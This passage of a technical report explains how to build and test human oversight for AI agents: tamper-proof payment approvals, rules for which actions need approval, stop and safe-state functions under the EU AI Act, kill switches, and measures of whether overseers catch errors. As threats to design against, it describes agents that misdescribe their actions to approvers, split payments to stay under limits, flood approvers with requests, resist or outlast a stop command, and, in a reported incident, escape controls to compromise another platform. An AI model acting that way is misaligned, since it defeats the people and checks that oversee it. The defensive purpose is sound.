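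| 9.2.4 | 2 | Give each approval a nonce (a value that never repeats) and accept it only once | One approval pays the same invoice twice |
| 9.2.5 | 2 | Reject an approval after a defined maximum time | An approval from March releases a payment in June, after the shop has cancelled the order |
| 9.2.6 | 3 | Where rollback is feasible, define and test actions that undo the effect, and trigger rollback or containment on failure | The transfer fails but the shop's books still show the invoice as paid |

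A contract should take the numbers, levels and wording from version 1.0, because OWASP edited the chapter after April. For example, the draft called for rotating an agent's credentials on a defined schedule and on signs of compromise, but version 1.0 requires only the schedule. Beard confirms that version 1.0 still covers human approval for high-impact actions.

Under the draft, the payment of 12,000 euros could get through a system that meets Level 1. Clicking a button labelled "Pay supplier?" counts as explicit human approval even if the button shows no amount. The protections against altered, repeated and outdated approvals apply only from Level 2. The draft sets no maximum expiry time, so a company could choose ten minutes or a year.

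The display requirement matters because the agent may describe its own action misleadingly. In its top ten risks for agentic applications, OWASP (2025) reports that polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions. Kodathala and colleagues constructed a case in which a user wants to send a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider. The agent's description of the email left out the copy, and all 15 language models that stood in for the approver approved the email. When the gate instead generated the description from the actual call, the description listed both recipients and all 15 models refused.

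Even a full and exact display of an action can leave out its consequences. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, had a coding agent run an approved command that saves changes to a project. In 9 of 20 runs, a script already in the project added an edit that the approval did not cover. The command exactly matched the one on the approved list, so checking its parameters would have found nothing wrong. A payment is easier to control because the gate can check all of its parameters, whereas a command can start other programs.

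### A payment changed after approval

The purchasing agent proposes to pay a packaging supplier 1,200 euros, and the finance manager approves it at 10:02. Before the payment goes out, the amount changes to 12,000 euros. An attacker who controls the agent may have changed it, or faulty software may have reread the amount from the conversation, which had continued after the approval.

The gate can detect the change with a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as on the data:

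code = MAC(key; action, parameters, requester, context, nonce, expiry)

When the manager approves, the gate computes the code from the data it displayed. Just before execution, it computes the code again from the call it is about to carry out. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Field | What the manager approved | What arrives for execution |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pay_supplier | pay_supplier |
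| Amount | 1,200.00 euros | 12,000.00 euros |
| Recipient | Account ending 4471 | Account ending 4471 |
| Invoice | 08830 | 08830 |
| Requester | Purchasing agent P-3 | Purchasing agent P-3 |
| Context | Session S-207 | Session S-207 |
| Nonce | 61fa | 61fa |
| Expiry | 10:12 | 10:12 |
| Code | 7c1e | b290 |

The gate refuses the payment because the codes differ. Someone who can change the amount still needs the key to produce a matching code, so the key has to be stored where the agent cannot read it.

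The software also has to label each field before combining them. If it joins them without labels or separators, an amount of 1200 followed by invoice 08830 gives 120008830, and so does an amount of 12000 followed by invoice 8830. Both payments would get the same code. The software also has to write every amount in one standard form, or it will refuse a legitimate payment because one program wrote "1200" and another "1,200.00".

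A gate can avoid part of the problem by storing the approved call and executing only the stored copy, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does. The agent then cannot change the amount after approval. The code is still useful if someone alters the stored copy.

A MAC is weak evidence for an outside auditor, because an administrator who holds the key can forge an approval. A digital signature can provide better proof, because the manager's phone holds the private key and the auditor needs only the public key to check the signature. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record in which the approver's key signs a fingerprint of the action along with the applicable policy, a nonce and a validity period. *OASNT* (2026) proposes a token that also covers the text the person read, which would help if the manager later disputes what the screen showed. Both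 are Internet-Drafts, not yet standards.

A signature is still meaningful only if the screen accurately shows what the manager is signing. Kodathala and colleagues point out that WebAuthn, the common technology for signing with a phone, signs the data without showing it, so the manager has to rely on what the web page shows.

Binding an approval to its content is established practice in payments. European rules for remote payments require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. Software for AI agents often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and carry out their calls. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure binding, the action could change after approval. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider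 could verify.

### Testing the gate

The assessor can run the following tests on a copy of the system connected to a dummy payment service. Each test starts with a new request for 1,200 euros, which the finance manager approves in all but the last two tests.

| What the assessor does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing, as a control | One payment of 1,200 euros |
| Changes the action to a customer refund | Refusal, code does not match |
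| Changes the amount to 12,000 euros | Refusal, code does not match |
| Changes one digit of the recipient's account | Refusal, code does not match |
| Names another agent as the requester | Refusal, code does not match |
| Presents the approval in another session | Refusal, code does not match |
| Replaces the nonce with a new one | Refusal, code does not match |
| Moves the expiry time back by an hour | Refusal, code does not match |
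| Sends the call again after it has run | Refusal, approval already used |
| Sends the call twice at the same moment | One payment and one refusal |
| Sends the call one minute after expiry | Refusal, approval expired |
| Approves from an account without authority | Refusal, approver not authorised |
| Leaves the request unanswered | No payment |

The assessor should compare the results with the dummy service's own list of payments. A gate fails if it reports a refusal after the payment has gone out. The control row is necessary because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass most of the tests.

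Single use is the property most likely to fail in ways that a simple replay doesn't reveal. A gate that keeps its list of used nonces only in memory loses the list when it restarts, so the assessor should restart the gate and replay a recently used approval before it expires. If the bank makes a payment but its confirmation never arrives, the gate has used up the approval but can't determine whether the money has left. It should check the payment's status with the bank before requesting a new approval, or the manager may unknowingly approve a second payment.

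To test the display, the assessor can submit a payment with a very long reference, or an email with forty recipients, and check that the approver can see all of it.

### Deciding which actions need approval

None of these protections applies to an action that the gate has classified as harmless. This makes classification the hardest part, and the April draft contains little guidance on it. It lists examples, such as financial transfers, destructive deletions and changes to user access, and refers to Chapter 14 for the policy on which decisions count as high-risk and who may approve them. Version 1.0 has only 12 chapters, so a company needs its own policy on both.

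A fixed list of actions is the simplest approach. An agentic AI framework in LatticeFlow's atlas includes deletion, external communications and payments among the irreversible actions that need approval. An assessor can test a list quickly by triggering every item on it. But lists go out of date, so if the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit and nobody adds it to the list, the agent can issue credit without approval. Broad items can also require too many approvals, because "external communications" would include every reply to a customer.

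A company can keep the agent from changing the list. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed mandate in which a person specifies what the agent may do and which actions need fresh approval. Each action then carries one marker if it falls within the mandate and another if a person approved that specific action. An investigator could use these markers to tell standing permission from individual approval, which would not be possible if the log labelled both "authorised".

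Rules based on consequences can also cover tools that nobody has listed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The gate first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Calls to the new store-credit tool would therefore go to a person until someone wrote a rule for it. According to the paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones become a burden to maintain.

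It is also often hard to tell whether an action is reversible. On some systems, the shop can recall an email within seconds of sending it, but not after the recipient has read it. The shop can ask for a payment back, but the supplier may refuse.

Risk scoring combines several factors into one number, such as the probability of an error multiplied by the loss. A payment of 1,200 euros to a new supplier with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of 36 euros. A payment of 12,000 euros to a familiar supplier with a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of 12 euros. With a threshold of 30 euros, only the smaller payment goes to a person. This could be a sensible use of the manager's time, but only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. To confirm an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 3,000 past payments without an error.

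| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Easy to test completely | Misses new tools and unlisted uses |
| Reversibility and value | Can cover unfamiliar actions | People disagree about what is reversible |
| Risk score | Directs attention to the likeliest losses | Depends on estimates that are hard to check |

### Harm from steps below the threshold

All three approaches can fail if they examine each action separately. Suppose the shop requires approval for payments of 1,000 euros or more. An agent could then make twelve payments of 990 euros, 11,880 euros in total, without the manager's approval. An attacker may split a payment deliberately, but an agent might also do it without any attack if it has learned that smaller payments go through faster.

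The obvious remedy is to count the total. The April draft requires this at Level 2 for each chain of requests, with a hard stop when the total passes a threshold. An agent could avoid this limit by starting a new chain for each payment, so the shop should also keep totals by recipient and across all its agents.

OWASP's penetration testing standard calls for cumulative risk scores that decay over time. Decay prevents old, harmless actions from blocking an agent forever, but a patient attacker can exploit it. Suppose the shop holds a payment when the running total for a recipient reaches 2,000 euros, and the total halves every week. If an agent pays a recipient 990 euros a week, the total rises to 990, then 1,485, and never exceeds 1,980. The recipient gets 51,480 euros in a year without any payment being held. A second limit on the annual total, without decay, would stop this.

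Totals don't help when the steps differ in kind. An agent might update a supplier's bank details, which costs nothing and is easy to reverse, and later pay that supplier's usual 800-euro invoice. Each step looks routine, but together they can send the money to a thief. The shop needs a rule for this combination, such as requiring approval for any payment to an account changed in the last 30 days.

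AARM, a specification for software that checks agents' actions as they run, requires the software to consider earlier actions in the session and the agent's stated intent, so a policy that evaluates each action in isolation does not comply. This requirement is useful, but software that considers only the current session would miss the change of bank details if it happened the week before. AARM also allows the software to modify an action instead of blocking it. The software has to make any modification before the manager sees the action, or the approval will not match what the software executes.

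An assessor can test for these gaps by running sequences of actions on the test copy. The sequences should include a split payment, a slow series of payments, and a change of bank details followed by an invoice, each with a harmless counterpart. For each harmful sequence, the assessor records how much money was paid out before the gate first held a payment.

### Broad and narrow approval duties

The argument for broad approval duties is that an unnecessary request takes a few minutes to answer, while skipping a necessary one can cause irreversible damage. A control in LatticeFlow's atlas describes the risk of executing high-impact actions without human oversight as "unacceptable". A broad duty is also easier to test than a score and harder to evade by splitting payments. It is probably the better choice for an agent that acts a few times a day.

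The work of approving actions grows with their number. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that unchanged approval gates and reviews are stalling the productivity gains from coding agents. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its figures show why the workload is a problem. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its model Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Reviews had to scale up to avoid becoming a bottleneck, but the engineers still keep final approval.

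Frequent requests may also lead people to click "approve" by reflex. A compromised agent can exploit this by sending requests until one is approved. None of the six AISVS requirements limits the number of requests, and Kodathala and colleagues found no limit in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure this. Their own gateway has limits, but flooding still succeeded against it 45% to 60% of the time. Their approver was simulated, so these rates may not hold for real managers. An assessor can at least check that the gate merges duplicate requests, caps the number waiting and locks out an agent after repeated refusals.

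The shop can estimate what each threshold would cost. Suppose its agent makes 400 payments a day. Of these, 360 are under 1,000 euros and average 200 euros, and the other 40 average 5,000 euros. Checking a payment takes three minutes.

| Payments that need approval | Requests per day | Review time per day | Share of the money reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 20 hours | 100% |
| 1,000 euros or more | 40 | 2 hours | 74% |
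| 1,000 euros or more, plus a random 5% of the rest | 58 | 2.9 hours | 75% |

The random sample hardly changes the share of money reviewed, but it has about a 46% chance of holding at least one of the twelve 990-euro payments, so an attacker can no longer be sure that small payments will go through unseen. Together with the limits on totals, random sampling seems a better use of the manager's time than reviewing 400 requests a day.

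A threshold chosen this way is also easy to weaken later. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes five permission settings in the coding agent Claude Code, from requiring approval for every dangerous action to never requiring it. Someone in a hurry may well switch to the last one. The assessor should check the setting on the live system, find out who can change it, and look in the configuration log for periods when approval was turned off.

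## Stopping, overriding and reversing a running system

An approval gate holds only the actions its rules select. The rest take effect at once, and if one turns out to be wrong, someone has to correct the result or halt the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to make both possible, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 covers the details.

The German enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Oversight was originally in Part 1 of the standard, with logging and transparency, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still placed it there in February. A contract written then that cites "EN 18229-1" for oversight now cites the wrong part.

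### Disregard, override, reverse and safe state

CEN-CENELEC's table of contents lists four intervention functions under clause 5.7: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three match Article 14(4)(d), on a system's output, and the last matches Article 14(4)(e), on intervening in the system's operation or stopping it. The headings don't define the functions, so this section's table uses the ordinary meaning of the words and a bank's loan-scoring model as the example.

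| Function | Article | What the loan officer does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | 14(4)(d) | Ignores the score and decides from the application | Another program has already used the score to lower the applicant's card limit |
| Override | 14(4)(d) | Changes "reject" to "approve" before the bank replies | A nightly rescoring run changes it back |
| Reverse | 14(4)(d) | Withdraws a rejection that the bank has already sent | A credit agency keeps its copy of the rejection |
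| Safe state transition | 14(4)(e) | Halts the model, so that applications go to staff | The bank has too few staff to process them |

An officer can disregard an AI system's score only while the score is still advice. If an agent pays refunds itself, its supervisor has no advice to disregard and can override a refund only if the software briefly holds it before payment. After payment, the supervisor can try to reverse it. Stopping the agent prevents further refunds but doesn't recover money already paid. An assessor therefore has to test disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping separately, because a working stop button is no evidence that the other three functions work.

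AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. These records make overrides easy to test. At a bank, for example, the assessor changes twenty decisions, waits for the nightly run, and compares the officer's entries with the letters the bank would send.

Article 14(4)(d) also requires that the overseer be able to decide not to use the system at all. A bank's officers can hardly do this if the bank has dismissed the credit staff who could assess applications without the system.

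### Reviewing afterwards, responding to alerts and watching live

The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the refund example, a supervisor might check a sample of last week's refunds, hold a payment after an alert, or watch the agent's actions on a screen. Retrospective review can lead to a reversal or a repair but comes too late to prevent the first harm. Intervention after an alert can work only as well as the detector and the alert queue. Continuous monitoring may require a person to follow more actions than they can, since someone watching 20 agents that each make five tool calls a second would have to follow 100 calls a second.

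AESIA's non-binding guide divides oversight differently. A human in the loop validates each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop can reverse the result after the system has acted on its own. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems because later correction may not undo the harm, but it acknowledges that there are often too many actions for a person to validate each one. A provider that relied only on retrospective review would use one of the draft's categories but go against AESIA's usual advice.

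The draft also has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", but the headings don't show whether the standard will set a number of seconds, or what a provider must do when nobody could react in time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the oversight standard to cover every element of Article 14 and, where applicable, to include test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. However, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, doubts that a standard can prescribe oversight measures for every system. It expects rules on how providers select, implement and test the measures. A method for setting a reaction time therefore seems more likely than one figure for all systems.

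A provider has to compare the time available to stop a harm with the time needed to stop it. The time available runs from the first wrong action until the harm becomes unacceptable. The time needed covers detecting the problem, alerting a person, waiting for their decision, and waiting for the stop to take effect. If the time needed is longer, human intervention can't be the main safeguard against that harm.

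Assessors should not readily accept a provider's claim that intervention is infeasible, because feasibility often depends on how fast the provider lets the system run. They should ask whether a slower system would still do its job. A car's emergency braking would not work if it were slowed down, but an agent that pays suppliers can usually wait a few minutes.

### What an agent can do in 30 seconds

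The number of calls before a stop takes effect is:

calls = calls per second × number of agents × seconds

Suppose a supervisor needs 30 seconds to read an alert, decide and press the stop button. An agent that makes five tool calls a second makes 150 calls in that time, and 20 such agents make 3,000. If the alert first takes two minutes to arrive, the 20 agents make 15,000 calls before they stop.

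Whether this matters depends on what each call can do:

| What each call does | One agent, 30 seconds | Twenty agents, 30 seconds | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.01 euros in model use | 1.50 euros | 30 euros | Stop button |
| Refunds 90 euros | 13,500 euros | 270,000 euros | Rate limit, then stop button |
| Sends a confidential file to an outsider | The first call does the harm | The first call does the harm | Prior block |
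| Deletes the only copy of a database | The first call does the harm | The first call does the harm | Prior block |

A stop button works well against harm that builds up slowly from many small actions, but it can't prevent harm done by a single call, so calls that can do such harm need an approval gate or a ban.

Refunds are in between. If the shop can tolerate a loss of 1,000 euros, one agent that issues five wrong refunds a second reaches that amount in about 2.2 seconds. No supervisor can react that fast, but the shop can slow the agent down. The agent normally issues about 12 refunds an hour, so a limit of 30 an hour would rarely delay its normal work. An hourly cap, however, would let all 30 refunds go out in the first six seconds, for a loss of 2,700 euros. If the shop instead allows one refund every two minutes, the loss takes 22 minutes to pass 1,000 euros. This gives the supervisor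 time to react, though a few customers wait slightly longer for their money. If the shop runs 20 agents, the limit has to apply to their combined refunds.

### Budgets, circuit breakers and group shutdown

*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the April draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, includes limits that work without a person. Beard confirms that version 1.0 still covers execution budgets, loop control and circuit breakers, but its numbers and levels may differ from those in the draft.

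| Draft number | Level | What the company must have |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1.1 | 1 | Limits on recursion depth, parallel work, elapsed time, tokens and money for each execution |
| 9.1.2 | 2 | Running totals for each chain of requests, with a hard stop at the threshold |
| 9.1.3 | 2 | Circuit breakers, which end execution when it exceeds a budget |
| 9.1.4 | 3 | Tests of runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures, to confirm safe termination and consistent data |
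| 9.8.5 | 3 | Limits on the combined rate of actions by a group of agents |
| 9.8.6 | 3 | Shutdown of all or selected agents within a set time, with no new agents starting |

Recursion depth is the number of levels of agents allowed below the first one. If each agent may start five others, down to a depth of four, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. A budget of 2 euros per agent would allow the whole task to cost 1,562 euros, which is why the running total for the chain is necessary.

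A running total can also fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose a chain has spent 990 of its 1,000 euros, and 20 agents check the total at the same moment before spending 50 euros each. All of them see that money is left, and the total rises to 1,990 euros. The software can prevent this by reserving the money before each call. A test with a single agent would pass, so an assessor has to approach the limit with many agents at once to find the fault.

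According to the draft's scope note, a cap on token spending at the gateway to the model does not satisfy the budget requirements. The software that runs the agents has to enforce the limits itself. This makes sense because a gateway receives separate model calls and may lack the information to group them by task. But a coding agent might be able to edit the software that runs it. VDE reads Article 14 as requiring constraints that the system cannot override, so a company with such an agent should also keep a cap outside that software.

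Circuit breakers trip only when an agent exceeds a set budget, so they may not stop one that emails a customer list to a stranger. Another Level 3 requirement partly addresses this by calling for automatic throttling, isolation or termination when monitoring detects unsafe group behaviour, such as agents flooding one another with messages.

The draft oddly requires group shutdown only at Level 3. A shop could follow OWASP's advice to aim for Level 2 and still have no way to stop its 20 refund agents together. Even at Level 3, the shop sets its own response time, and an hour would meet the requirement as worded.

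Some companies want to automate the decision to shut down as well. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Automatic shutdown removes the 30-second delay, but false alarms then cause outages. With a million sessions a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of them would trigger about 100 shutdowns a day. Many companies could accept this if each shutdown ended one session and made one customer start again, but not if each one stopped the whole service. Software should therefore probably shut down the whole service only on much stronger evidence.

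### What continues after the stop command

Axios also points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Suppose a shop recalls a faulty product and uses 20 agents to refund the buyers. One main agent has divided the work among 19 sub-agents. A supervisor notices that the amounts are wrong and stops the main agent. Much of the work can still continue:

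| What remains | In the recall example | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions already sent | The bank has accepted 14 refunds and will pay them | Ask the bank to cancel those it still can |
| Half-finished transactions | The bank has paid a refund, but the order still shows it as due | Check the payment's status and correct the order |
| Queued jobs | 200 refund requests are waiting for a nightly program | Freeze the queue |
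| Valid credentials | An access token works for another 50 minutes | Make the payment service refuse it |
| Copies elsewhere | The 19 sub-agents are still running on other servers | Prevent new starts, then end every process |

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises guidance that treats shutdown as stopping a single entity. An agent may already have delegated tasks, distributed keys to outside services and started parallel work, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". The article favours layered controls: an immediate stop that saves the agent's state and logs the event, a way to reverse changes and isolate the agent, protection for messages between agents, and rate and spending limits that apply beforehand.

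Many hosting platforms automatically restart a process that ends unexpectedly, so if a supervisor kills the sub-agents first, the platform may start 19 new ones. The shop should first prevent new starts, then block payments and freeze the queue, and end the processes last.

Blocking payments is the most reliable step only if the approval gate alone holds the payment credentials. Closing the gate then stops new payments, even from copies that nobody has found. The gate should still report the status of earlier payments, or staff will be unable to sort out the half-finished ones. If the agents hold their own tokens, cancelling those tokens may not work immediately, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time and so accept a cancelled token until it expires. Using tokens that last five minutes greatly reduces this problem. The April draft requires rapid revocation of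 credentials on suspected compromise, but only at Level 3.

A stop can also affect more than the agent it is meant for. MuleSoft reports that on most platforms the only way to stop one agent is to shut down the software environment it shares with others, which takes healthy agents offline and still takes several minutes. MuleSoft sells a product that stops agents individually, so it may overstate how common this problem is, but an assessor can easily check whether a particular platform has it. If it does, supervisors may hesitate to use the stop, and an agent running at the speed given earlier makes 1,500 more calls in five minutes.

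It also matters who can stop the system. CEN-CENELEC intends the oversight standard mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, but VDE notes that deployers must suspend use when risks or malfunctions arise. If only the provider can halt a hosted system, a deployer with an urgent problem at the weekend has to wait for the provider's support staff to respond.

### A safe state for three systems

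AESIA recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and a continuity plan for the process it supports. The plan matters because stopping a system can cause harm. The safe state depends on what people or other systems are relying on at that moment.

In a safe state, a customer-service chatbot could stop generating replies and calling tools, tell the customer that it is unavailable, and pass the conversation to a person. A blank screen would be worse, especially for a customer who is reporting a stolen card. FeatBit's *Manual Override for AI* argues against shutting down more than necessary, and suggests that a support assistant with a refund problem might continue in search-only mode. This is reasonable if a refund rule is faulty, but riskier after a prompt injection, because an assistant that can still search might show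 an attacker another customer's data.

A trading agent is harder to stop safely. Suppose it buys shares for 1 million euros and is about to sell futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If it is stopped between the two trades and the shares then fall 3%, the firm loses 30,000 euros. Selling everything at once is also unsafe as a default, because a large forced sale can push the price down. In a better safe state, the agent places no new orders, the software cancels all unexecuted orders, and a human trader takes over the open positions. The trader must be able to place the missing protective trade, so the stop should not lock the whole account. EU rules on algorithmic trading already require investment firms to be able to cancel their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency.

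Switching off a medical device may be the most dangerous option. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose AI proposes each dose for a doctor to validate or adjust. If the AI stops, the doctor can set the dose without it. A pump that adjusts insulin automatically needs a safe state to fall back on, because many patients become seriously ill within hours without insulin, and too much can be dangerous even sooner. The safe state might be a background rate that the doctor has set in advance, together with an alarm, but pausing the insulin may be safer if the patient's blood sugar is already low. The provider therefore has to define the safe state as a rule that depends on the patient's condition, and test it for each condition.

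### Testing the stop

A demonstration in which someone presses the button and an idle agent goes quiet proves very little. The assessor should stop the system under load, at moments that its developers did not choose. For the refund agents, the test could run as follows:

1. The assessor sets up copies of the live system with a dummy payment service and starts 20 agents at peak load, including sub-agents and queued jobs.
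2. A program gives the stop command in 60 separate runs, each at a random moment, through the same interface that the supervisor uses.
3. The assessor measures the time to last effect, from the command until the agents' last change in any outside system. The figure comes from the receiving systems' own records, since an agent's log may end before its effects do.
4. The assessor lists every process that is still running and every new one that has started.
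5. A script compares payments with orders and reports any that disagree.
6. The assessor restarts the agents and checks that they don't pay any refund twice.

The assessor has to keep watching each copy until its longest-lived token has expired and the next scheduled jobs have run. Otherwise the assessor will miss a refund that the nightly program pays at 2 a.m.

Load matters because some faults appear only if the stop comes at the wrong moment. Suppose each refund takes four seconds, including 0.2 seconds when the bank has paid but the order doesn't yet show it. If one agent is busy, a random stop has a 5% chance of falling in that gap. With 20 busy agents working independently, the chance that at least one is in the gap is 64% (1 - 0.95 to the power of 20). The assessor should also pause the software at each known step and stop it there, because random timing may miss a very short gap.

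The results might look like this:

| Measurement | Requirement | Result in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last effect | At most 10 seconds | 3 seconds in the median run, 41 minutes in the worst |
| Processes running after one minute | None | None in 58 runs, one in 2 runs |
| New agents after the command | None | None |
| Refunds paid but still shown as due | None after reconciliation | 4 |
| Refunds paid twice after the restart | None | 3 |

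The system fails, even though the median is well within the limit. In the worst run, a queued job used a token that was still valid and paid a refund 41 minutes after the stop. Three of the four refunds that the order records still showed as due were paid twice, because the restarted agents relied on those records. The shop should make its agents check with the payment service before they pay. Even 60 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, so a system that can do serious harm needs more runs.

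The assessor should test the automatic limits in the same way, by starting an endless loop and a task that keeps creating sub-agents. The assessor should also use the agent's own account to try to cancel the stop, raise the agent's budget and restart the agent. Each attempt should fail.

In these runs a program presses the button, so the runs don't include the 30 seconds that the supervisor needs. The company can measure the supervisor's response time, from the arrival of an alert to the stop command, in unannounced drills, some of them at night. If the supervisor takes 90 seconds, the 20 agents make 9,000 calls instead of 3,000, and the company has to lower its rate limits or require approval for more actions.

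## Measuring whether human overseers catch errors

A drill can measure how quickly a supervisor presses the stop button after an alert. But many errors trigger no alert and are caught only if the person looking at the output notices them. A loan officer who can override a score with two clicks may still never do so, because every score looks plausible.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have had adequate training and been told about their tendency to trust AI too much. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time, and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary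 and replace bad decisions with good ones.

Checklists are quick, and auditors already use them for other products. But a company can tick every box and still have overseers who approve everything. It is also hard to say when a checklist is complete, because an auditor could always add another item on the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

An experiment directly measures whether overseers catch errors, which is the law's aim, but small companies rarely employ people who can design and analyse user studies. The results may not carry over to other workplaces, and it is unclear whether a company must repeat the study after each software update or change of staff. Having no concrete standard would be worse, because almost any arrangement could then count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one possible.

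Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it could leave out the cases that matter most. A missing stop button is a clear failure that needs no experiment to confirm it. A fully ticked checklist also looks clear, so the system could skip the experiment, even though the checklist is almost no evidence that the overseers catch errors. For a system that can do serious harm, it would make more sense to use the checklist to decide whether the system is ready for an experiment.

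### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a framework that psychologists use to study how people find faint signals in noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system. A loan officer who reviews a recommendation can produce four outcomes:

| | The recommendation is wrong | The recommendation is right |
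|---|---|---|
| The officer rejects it | Hit | False alarm |
| The officer accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that the officer rejects. Two further measures combine these rates. Sensitivity, written d', describes how well the officer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Response bias, written c, describes how much evidence the officer wants before rejecting one:

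d' = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)

c = -½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For an officer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, d' is 0.84 - (-1.28), or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. A positive c means the officer leans towards accepting.

| Officer | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
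|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer above | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| A more suspicious one | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | -0.6 |
| A more trusting one | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| One who rejects everything | 100% | 100% | None | Always rejects |

The top three officers are equally good at recognising errors and differ only in how readily they reject. The last officer reads no applications but has a perfect hit rate, and so would score highest on a test that counts only hits.

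Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, an officer who accepts everything is right 99% of the time, while the officer who catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 10% of the correct ones is right about 90% of the time. This happens because accuracy mixes up how well people can distinguish two things with how cautious they are, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

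A low d' and a high c also need different remedies. If officers can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, they may need more information or better training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that successful monitoring requires detecting the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time can prevent. An officer who sees the score but not the applicant's payslips will miss a misread income. If officers can recognise errors but hardly ever reject anything, the bank should look at its targets and at how much work a rejection creates for officers.

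### Why people miss rare errors

Suppose the officer with a d' of 2.1 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the best response bias is:

c = ln((1 - p) / p) / d'

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.06% |

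When errors are rare, the officer who makes the fewest mistakes overall misses about six in seven errors. The officer is as able to spot errors as when they are common, but a slightly odd application is now much more likely to be harmless than wrong, so accepting it is usually right.

Overseers also get tired and lose focus. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch. This helps distinguish two possible causes of a lower hit rate late in the day, lower sensitivity and a greater readiness to accept.

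A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. But a bank can influence its officers' response bias. If it convinces them that missing an error is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, then by the same calculation they would catch 86% of wrong recommendations even when only 1% of recommendations are wrong, though they would also question about one in seven correct ones.

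### Experiments on automation bias

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
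|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures don't describe any real product. The 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and readers might well catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer.

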